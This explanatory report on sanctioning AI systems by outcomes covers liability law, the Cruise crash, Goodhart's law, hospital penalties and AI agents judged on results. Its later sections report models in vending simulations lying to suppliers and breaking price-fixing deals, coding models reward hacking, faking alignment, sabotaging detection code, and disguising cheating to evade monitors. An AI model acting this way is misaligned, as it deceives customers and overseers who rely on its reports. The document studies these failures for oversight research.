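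Governments can respond by requiring developers to hold more capital or buy insurance. Insurance would help victims, but it gives a developer no added reason to do safety work unless the premium depends on that work. To set such a premium, an insurer would have to inspect how the developer operates, and sanctions on outcomes were supposed to replace that inspection.

A penalty also requires somebody to be left to impose it. If an AI system killed most people or permanently took power from them, no court could fine its developer and no customers could switch to a competitor. In Mohseni's model, such an act would have a zero chance of detection, even if everybody saw it happen. The developer might still hold back because the disaster would kill its own staff, but that motive exists without any sanction.

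### Liability for the harm or for carelessness

Courts also have to choose between judging results and judging conduct. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to examine what they did.

Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability against defendants who cannot pay in full. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and halves the chance of a disaster, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Under strict liability, a company that takes the precaution still has a one in 2,000 chance of losing everything, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only a 2,000th of its wealth. The company will take the precaution only if its wealth is at least $2 billion. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if disaster strikes. The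 precaution therefore saves it a 1,000th of its wealth, which justifies the expense for a company worth at least $1 billion. This advantage disappears if courts cannot tell whether the company took reasonable care.

This is the core of law professor Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability in a 2024 paper on catastrophic risk from AI. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still expose the public to a large risk. A court deciding a negligence claim would mostly ask whether the developer had skipped a known precaution, and seldom whether it should have invented a better one or kept the system off the market. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to consider these options, because it must pay for the harm even if it wasn't negligent.

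For catastrophes that no court could compensate, Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the developer risked a much larger one. Suppose the same carelessness creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million. Because the smaller accident has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, a court would have to add $10 billion to its damages to charge the developer for that expected harm. The developer would then be charged before any catastrophe happened, but many developers could not pay $10 billion either, which is one reason Weil also favours compulsory insurance.

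Bryan Choi, another American law professor, argued for negligence in 2024 because it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. Other critics object that strict liability makes developers pay for harm that users caused or that nobody could have prevented, while most of the benefits of AI go to other people. A useful system might then never reach the market. The case for strict liability seems strongest for harms large enough to matter but small enough for the developer to pay for. Neither rule is enough for catastrophes, since both rely on payment after the event.

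European law has moved some way towards strict liability. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault.

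The United States has no general federal law on liability for harm caused by AI, so most claims rely on state law. Victims can sue for negligence or argue that the system was a defective product. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI. Many states judge a product's design by comparing its risks with those of a feasible alternative, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful. Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

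### The suspension of Cruise

Regulators can act faster than courts, sometimes after a single harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* describes how the taxi drove over her and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver.

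The count of one serious crash proved very little about the safety of Cruise's cars. They had driven about five million driverless miles, mostly in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 0.39 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, so people driving the same distance would have had about two. The details of the crash were much stronger evidence. After hitting the woman, the car stopped and then pulled over with her underneath it. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Any car running that software might do the same thing, which an attentive human driver would almost never do.

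The department said it suspended Cruise both because its cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. In January 2024 a law firm hired by Cruise reported that staff had intended to rely on the video to inform officials, that connection problems may have interrupted it, and that staff had not told officials about the dragging. Later that year Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

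Nobody knows whether California would have suspended the permits if Cruise had described the crash fully on the first day. The department had reacted more mildly that August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. A regulator who judges a company by its results still needs honest reports of them, and the threat of a sanction gives the company a reason to leave things out.

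Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its fines from two regulators and federal prosecutors totaled only about $2.1 million. Losing permission to operate did far more damage, because Cruise could not recover while its cars were off the road. In December 2024 General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

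### Near misses

Regulators don't have to wait for somebody to get hurt. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and near misses are usually much more common than the harm itself. The two are related by

harm rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss causes harm.

Suppose permission checks block 99 of every 100 attempts by a coding agent to delete the wrong database. To rule out a rate of one deletion in 10,000 tasks, the company has to rule out a rate of one attempt in 100 tasks. By the rule of three, that takes 300 tasks without an attempt, instead of 30,000 without a deletion.

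Near misses have exposed problems that Waymo's crash record did not. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so a sanction that depended on crashes would not have been triggered.

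The near misses also made it possible to test the remedy. Waymo said it had updated the software in all affected cars by mid-November 2025. But most of the incidents happened after that, and in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began to review whether the fix had worked. If the agency had waited for injuries to children, it might have waited for years. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

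A near miss is a useful substitute for a rare harm only if the two have the same causes. A car that fails to recognise a school bus's stop arm might pass the bus safely on an empty street or hit a child, and the difference may be luck. Fixing the recognition problem would prevent both. But suppose an update stops cars from passing buses on empty streets and does nothing when children are crossing. Violations would fall sharply, but children would be in as much danger as before. In the formula, the near-miss rate would go down and the chance that each near miss causes harm would go up. Surrogates fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to notice here because there are so few injuries to check against.

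Some disasters may have no near misses. A faulty update can disable a whole fleet without any earlier, smaller failure. A capable AI system that expected people to halt it might also do nothing suspicious until it was likely to succeed, much as Mohseni's model predicts that such a system will hide its capability. Near misses are most informative about accidents, where the system is not trying to hide them.

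A law that California passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report it even if nobody was hurt. But the developer has to notice the deception first, which it can do only by watching what the model does.

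## How sanctions distort the measure they rest on

Results can be noisy, late or rare even when nobody tries to influence them. Once sanctions depend on a result, people and AI systems also have a reason to influence it. This is one reason measures tend to become unreliable when used for control, a tendency known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy.

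### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In its basic set-up, a regulator cannot observe the goal itself and accepts whatever scores above a cutoff on a proxy.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the regulator selects for luck as well as quality. A company that keeps the ten coding agents with the lowest revert rates will keep some that were merely lucky, and their revert rates will probably rise next month. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is the easiest form to handle, because the company can estimate how much of a good score is luck and adjust for it.

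In the extremal form, selection leads to scores so unusual that the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose the company learned what revert rates mean from programmers whose rates ranged from 2% to 10%. An agent with a rate of 0.1% may be excellent, or it may make only trivial changes that nobody would bother to undo. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

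In the causal form of Goodhart's law, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the quality it is meant to track. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests how this could happen with the length of an AI system's answers. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a company that requires a manager's approval for every revert will lower its revert rate without improving any code.

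The distortion is adversarial when the people or systems being measured have different aims from whoever is measuring them. According to a popular story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a company that rewarded its AI agents for each bug they fixed could end up with agents that introduce bugs.

An adversary can also act before the regulator chooses. Suppose a developer wants customers to depend on its software libraries and knows that customers choose agents by revert rate. It could train its agent to build every change around those libraries, making the changes hard to undo. Customers who selected agents with low revert rates would then also be selecting for dependence on the developer.

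Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms, so they arise even if no AI system anticipates a sanction. A system can also exploit a measure without foresight, because training reinforces whatever happens to score well.

### Effort the measure misses

In the hidden-action model described earlier, a worker chose only how much care to take. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who also choose how to divide their effort among tasks, some of which the principal cannot measure well. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. George Baker analysed a related distortion in 1992, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version of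 the model.

Let *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂) be the agent's effort on two tasks. Each unit of effort on task *i* adds *f*ᵢ to the true value of the work and *g*ᵢ to the measured score. The value is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the score is *g*·*a*. Effort reduces the agent's payoff by |*a*|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts. The principal pays *b* for each point of the score. Deducting *b* for each missing point would have the same effect on effort, so *b* is also the strength of the sanction.

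The agent chooses *a* to maximise *b*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2, and the solution is

*a* = *b* · *g*.

A stronger sanction therefore produces more effort but never changes how the agent divides it. The total gain, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is

*b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2,

and it is largest when

*b* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|².

If the principal could observe effort directly, it would ask for *a* = *f*, and the gain would be |*f*|²/2. The best sanction based on the score achieves a share of this equal to

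(*f*·*g*)² / (|*f*|²|*g*|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*. If the score responds to effort in the same proportions as the value does, θ is zero and the principal loses nothing.

Suppose a coding agent can work on making its changes correct now or easy to maintain. Both matter equally, so *f* = (1, 1), but maintainability has little effect on the revert rate, so *g* = (1, 0.2). The best sanction has a strength of 1.2/1.04, or about 1.15, and achieves 1.44/2.08, or 69%, of the attainable gain.

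Now suppose the agent can also tamper with the measure, for instance by entangling its changes with other code so that nobody can easily revert them. Tampering adds nothing to the value and as much to the score as real work does, so *f* = (1, 1, 0) and *g* = (1, 0.2, 1). The best sanction now achieves only 1.44/4.08, or 35%. It is also about half as strong as before, at 0.59. A company that kept the old strength would lose almost everything:

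| Strength of sanction | Share of attainable gain, no tampering | Share of attainable gain, with tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.59 | 53% | 35% |
| 1.15 | 69% | 3% |
| 1.50 | 63% | −50% |

Weaker sanctions can be better because the benefit of extra effort grows in proportion to the sanction's strength, *b*, while the loss from it grows with *b*². When much of the effort goes into tampering, the loss overtakes the benefit at a lower strength. Above a strength of about 1.18, the company in the example would do better with no sanctions.

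A measure is safe to use if the actions that raise the score also raise the value the principal wants, and a principal can't tell this from past correlations. For example, a division's earnings and its company's share price may be closely correlated because both rise in a boom. But a manager paid on earnings still has little reason to make investments that pay off in ten years. Gibbons credits this point to Baker.

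Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by its distortion and the risk it imposes. If the agent dislikes risk, noise in the score reduces the best sanction to *f*·*g* / (|*g*|² + *r*σ²), where *r* is the strength of that dislike and σ² is the variance of the noise. Noise and distortion are therefore separate reasons for weaker sanctions, and only the noise shrinks when the company averages over more tasks.

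Holmström and Milgrom found that the best sanction can be zero when tasks compete for the agent's attention and the agent would do some work anyway. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and the value of its work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. If it has no reason to prefer either task, it can follow instructions and spend five hours on each, for a value of 25. If the principal rewards only one, the agent spends all ten hours on it and the value is zero. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the idea to an AI system told to fetch coffee. The system is also supposed to avoid hurting people on the way, so it has two tasks even if its designer thinks of them as one.

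Paying for outcomes works well when the measure covers most of what matters. Gibbons cites a company that began paying workers for each car windshield they installed. Output rose, partly because workers tried harder and partly because the scheme attracted faster workers. Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak ones. A software company could similarly have one agent do routine data conversion, with strict sanctions for errors, and another design its systems, with weaker sanctions.

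The form of a sanction can also distort effort, whatever the measure. Suppose the company punishes any agent with 16 or more failures in 100 tasks. An agent with three failures after 90 tasks can't reach 16, so the sanction gives it no reason to be careful with the last ten. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings had risen from the previous year, and they shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth.

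### When harder selection makes things worse

Training selects on a measure much more strongly than a company does when it picks the better of two coding agents, because training compares huge numbers of outputs and reinforces the ones that score highest. How much this strong selection improves the work depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

Suppose a system's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is an error unrelated to *V*. If both follow normal distributions and the error averages zero, the expected value of a system with score *u* is

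E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = μ + (σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)) · (*u* − μ),

where μ is the average value and σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of value and error. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of value. The company gets less than the score suggests, but stricter selection always helps.

This can change if extreme errors are more common. Let *h*(*v*) be the density of *V*. The average value of systems that score at least *t* is

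E[*V* | *U* ≥ *t*] = ∫ *v h*(*v*) P(*X* ≥ *t* − *v*) d*v* / ∫ *h*(*v*) P(*X* ≥ *t* − *v*) d*v*.

The formula weights each level of value by how common it is and by the chance that error makes up the rest of the score. To reach a cutoff of 10, a system worth 2 needs an error of at least 8, while a system worth 0 needs at least 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error is about 80 million times as likely, so a high score is strong evidence of value. If errors instead have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, and P(*X* ≥ *x*) = 1/*x*³, the smaller error is only about twice as likely. With a cutoff of 100, the better system is only 6% more likely to reach it. As the cutoff rises further, the error chances for all ordinary values become equal and cancel out, leaving E[*V*], the average value before any selection.

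*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this result for heavy-tailed errors that are independent of value, as long as extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. It also proves that expected value grows without limit if value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and have light enough tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with some heavy-tailed errors, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

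For example, suppose a company tests 10,000 agents whose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test measures quality perfectly, except that a flaw adds ten points to the scores of ten ordinary agents.

| Top scorers the company keeps | Agents with inflated scores among them | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 |
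| 10 | 10 | about 0 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but past some point it reverses those gains. The company would do best with a moderately high cutoff, though it could find that cutoff only with other evidence of quality.

Kwa and colleagues studied training on human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the AI system's answers. Developers usually penalise the system for departing too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the system can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty by occasionally producing an answer with an enormous, undeserved score. But when Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed.

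Even when errors have light tails, high scores may not indicate high value if the errors depend on value. In a counterexample from the same paper, the measure makes errors only for middling systems, and these errors are normally distributed with mean zero. The highest scores still come mostly from middling systems, because they have the best chance of a large error. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that heavy optimisation against small reward models made results worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops the theory without assuming independence.

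A company can limit the influence of extreme errors by capping scores, but real results sometimes have heavy tails too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI stock trader, which would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if its reward were capped.

### Whether more tools make the problem worse

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that every AI system shaped by a limited evaluation will neglect what the evaluation misses, and that the problem grows as systems gain tools. They start from five axioms: work has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, the agent's resources are limited, and combining tools creates new qualities to check.

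Let *w*ᵢ be the importance of quality *i* to the principal, *r*ᵢ the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as though a measured quality were worth λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ and an unmeasured one (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ. Wang and Huang's distortion index *D*ᵢ divides a quality's worth to the agent by its worth to the principal. The index equals 1 − λ, its lowest possible value, for every unmeasured quality. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into such a quality than the principal would want, and usually puts in less.

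The proof is sound within the model, but the result doesn't follow from the axioms alone. λ must also be above zero, meaning that the agent does not fully share the principal's aims, and each quality must depend only on the effort devoted to it, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion shrinks if work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

The index can rank equally important qualities by how much effort they will get, but a value above 1 doesn't mean a quality will get too much. Wang and Huang state that it does for any measured quality if effort is equally productive everywhere. As a counterexample, suppose three equally important qualities have indexes of 3, 1.1 and 0.5, and each improves with the square root of effort. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the indexes, which gives 86%, 12% and 2%. The middle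 quality gets far less than the ideal third even though its index is above 1.

Wang and Huang's other theorem concerns tools. With *T* tools, they assume at least

*T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2

qualities to check, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact. If the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than *T*², the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Suppose one pair in ten interacts and the company can afford three checks per tool. With 100 tools it could cover at most about half of the qualities, and with 1,000 tools about 6%.

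This result depends on the assumption that α stays constant. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, no matter how many tools there are, the number of interacting pairs grows only in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up. The theorem also gives every quality the same weight, although the 6% that the company checks could include most of what matters. Wang and Huang add that distortion gets worse as coverage falls, but their first theorem shows only that some distortion exists.

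In the multitask model, one overall result can stand in for many separate checks if it responds to every kind of effort in the right proportions. In that case θ is zero and the principal achieves the full gain. A customer's total cost of running a program over five years, for example, reflects bugs, speed and maintainability together, although it is noisy and arrives late. Wang and Huang argue that a single score covers only one dimension and so leaves almost everything uncontrolled, but their first theorem doesn't cover a measure like this, because it assumes that some qualities have no effect on the reward.

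Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent below some level of capability would put all its resources into the work, while an agent above it would also spend resources on making its work harder to evaluate. They also conjecture that the principal could then be worse off with a more capable agent. They give only a partial argument for the threshold. The tampering example above shows that a more capable agent can leave the principal worse off, since the best achievable gain falls from 69% to 35% when the agent acquires a new ability. Wang and Huang also propose giving the same model more tools to test whether the unmeasured qualities of its work decline.

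### Surgeons and their patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. A surgeon with a bad rate could lose patients and referrals, so publication worked as a sanction. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

Deaths after bypass surgery fell, and several studies concluded that care had improved. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues suspected that surgeons had instead chosen healthier patients. So they also followed elderly people admitted with heart attacks, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994.

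When they looked only at bypass patients, whose deaths the published measure counts, they too found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. But those patients had also become healthier. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, which indicates how ill they were, fell by about 4 to 5% relative to other states, while heart attack patients showed no such fall. Surgeons performed more bypass operations after heart attacks, and the whole increase went to healthier patients. Among the sickest patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%. Some estimates also showed more deaths in this group.

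Adjusting for illness didn't prevent this, because doctors know things about their patients that aren't recorded in any database. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates, though other surveys found little effect on decisions. Surgeons also had reason to be cautious because the samples were so small that a few unlucky deaths could put a good surgeon near the bottom of the list.

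Dranove and colleagues warn against reading their results too negatively. They could observe at most the first four years of reporting, and weak surgeons might later have improved or stopped operating. The reports also seem to have helped direct sicker heart attack patients to teaching hospitals. When the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

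### Hospitals and readmissions

The American government announced another such sanction in 2010. In October 2012, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals where unusually many patients returned within 30 days of treatment for heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. Medicare compared each hospital with the national average, so hospitals were in effect judged against one another, as nodules are. By late 2018 the penalties had reached nearly $2 billion, according to a researcher quoted by AJMC.

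*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that between 2006 and 2014 readmission rates fell from 18.9% to 16.0% for heart attacks, from 23.0% to 21.4% for heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% for pneumonia. Researchers dispute whether the policy caused deaths. A patient who dies at home is never readmitted, so a death can improve a hospital's score.

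Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays across four periods of two and a half years. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the program was announced, by another 0.49 points after the announcement, and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. The share did not increase for heart attack patients. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals had turned away people who needed to return.

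Khera and colleagues used much of the same data but fitted trends to monthly death rates. They found no significant change in the trend for deaths after discharge, either at the announcement or when the penalties began, and noted that deaths after heart failure had been rising since 2007. However, their margin of error means the policy could have raised the death rate after heart failure by nearly half a percentage point by October 2012. Unlike Dranove and colleagues, neither team had unaffected states for comparison, because the policy applied nationwide.

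Wadhera and colleagues also found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission for any of the three conditions. Perhaps hospitals sent dying patients home sooner, so that some deaths occurred in the weeks after discharge instead of in the hospital, without any added deaths. Other studies had mixed results. OR Manager's *Editor's Note* describes a study of 115,245 heart failure patients in which deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6% as readmissions fell. But *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports that, after heart attacks, deaths fell below the earlier trend among Black patients and stayed close to it among white patients. The policy probably reduced readmissions, but nobody has established whether it increased deaths.

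### Hard cases and new labels

AI systems and their developers could avoid hard cases as surgeons did. A coding agent could decline difficult tasks or hand them back to a person, and a driverless taxi company could stop running in heavy rain. Refusing is sometimes the right choice for a system that recognises its limits, but a company that counts only completed tasks can't distinguish good judgment from avoidance.

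Reclassification changes the record without changing who gets treated. A hospital can keep a returning patient under observation instead of formally admitting them, so the stay doesn't count as a readmission. A surgeon can record more of a patient's other illnesses, which raises the expected death rate and makes the same results look better. A coding agent could likewise undo its own faulty change and label the correction an improvement, or close a customer's complaint as a duplicate.

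Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who had an operation, which would make it harder for providers to select patients. A company could similarly judge a coding agent on every task it was assigned, including those it declined. It would have to count tasks rather than changes, because otherwise an agent could lower its revert rate by splitting its safe work into many small changes.

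## What AI systems have done when judged on results

### Shops run for profit

Shops are a good place to try judging AI by results because their owners already care about profit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the business runs for a simulated year, some suppliers are hostile, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

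In a July 2026 test, three models ran competing simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, but Opus 5 broke deals much more often. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, made price-fixing deals while secretly lowering its own prices, and lied to suppliers.

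Earlier models behaved similarly. When Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still performed poorly, according to a summary by the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

None of these models stood to gain or lose anything, because a benchmark doesn't retrain the models it tests. They pursued money because they were instructed to make as much as possible. The scores therefore show how models pursue a measure they have been given, but not how a sanction would change them. The scores also don't show that dishonesty increased earnings, because that would require a comparison with honest runs of the same model. Honest models could probably have made plenty of money, since Andon Labs once calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in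 the version without competitors. Breaking a price-fixing deal also benefits customers, who pay less. But an owner who looked only at the balance wouldn't learn about the lies, and would give more machines to the model that broke the most agreements.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. The first phase, in 2025, lost money for almost the opposite reason. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. The second phase went better. But as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, the experimenters had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so it was unclear which change had helped. A rule that retired models for losing money would have removed the one that was too generous and kept the one that lied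 to its suppliers.

Even financial results can be hard to interpret over a short period. Distill Intelligence credits Mona, an agent that Andon Labs tested in a real retail business, with 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, a figure that leaves out costs. Mona also lost money on one event for the sake of publicity, and the owner would have to wait to find out whether that was a mistake or a good investment.

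### Customer-service agents paid per resolution

Vendors of customer-service agents have money at stake. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, began charging 99 cents per resolved conversation in 2023. Under its terms, a conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory, or left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom could therefore charge for a conversation in which the customer had given up.

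Suppose 1,000 people contact a company, and the agent solves the problems of 500. Of the rest, 300 ask for a human and 200 give up. The vendor bills for 700 resolutions at $0.99 each, or $693, of which $198 is for people the agent didn't help. If a change to the agent made another 100 people give up instead of asking for a human, the vendor would earn $99 more. The company that hired the vendor would save the cost of 100 conversations with its staff, so its figures would probably improve too.

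A vendor can do this unintentionally. If it tries two versions of its agent and keeps the one with more resolutions, it may be keeping the one that frustrates more people into leaving. The company using the agent can protect itself by counting how many customers come back with the same problem, or by surveying those who left. Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, has used a stricter definition of a resolution. It waits 72 hours after the last message and then has a language model assess whether the conversation solved the problem. This is better evidence than a customer's silence, but the vendor controls the assessment that determines what it can bill.

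There is little public evidence on how many paid resolutions come from customers who gave up. The closest well-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. A year later its chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again. Its early figures may have been accurate, but they left out something that mattered to its customers.

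### Coding models rewarded for passing tests

Coding models are the best-studied case, although passing a test is further from a real-world result than making a sale is. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

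In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead a model to misbehave outside the tasks it is trained on. They gave a model some knowledge of how to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations where no test score was at stake. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

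Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. It helped more to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated as much as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This wider misbehaviour therefore seems to have depended on how the model interpreted cheating as well as on the reward.

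MacDiarmid and colleagues had told their model how to cheat, which might have affected the results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied reward hacking that arose without such help. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, ten times on difficult coding problems with a loophole in the tests. Without monitoring, all ten runs ended in reward hacking. With easier problems, which the model could solve 49% of the time at the start instead of 20%, 60% of runs did.

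The researchers then had a larger model judge each answer, and they penalised the answers it flagged as cheating. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, because the model learned to make its cheating look legitimate. After training, the model solved 12.7% of new problems, only slightly more than before. The judge's accuracy on the model's answers fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%, so switching to a new judge would not have solved the problem.

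The rewards in this experiment make it possible to work out when cheating pays. Code that ran earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flagged answer lost 3. Let *s* be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, *q* the chance that the monitor flags cheating, and *f* the chance that it flags an honest attempt. Cheating then earns 3.5 − 3*q* on average, and an honest attempt earns 3*s* + 0.5 − 3*f*. Honest work pays better when

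*q* − *f* > 1 − *s*.

Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor and a success rate of about 35%, cheating earns 0.8 and honest work about 1.25. The gap between the monitor's hit rate and its false alarm rate is then 80 percentage points, and it has to exceed 65 for honest work to earn more. With an 80% accurate monitor, the gap would be only 60 points and cheating would earn more. The same gap mattered in Mohseni's model, but in this one the difficulty of the work matters too. If honest attempts succeeded 70% of the time, a gap of just over 30 points would be enough.

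However, *q* changes while a model trains against the monitor. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors that made mistakes at random did at least as well as the real ones, even when they started out less accurate, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. Harsher penalties suppressed more cheating but also encouraged evasion. Under one of the harshest penalties, which relied on a monitor that read the model's internal activity, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers and had learned to satisfy the monitor.

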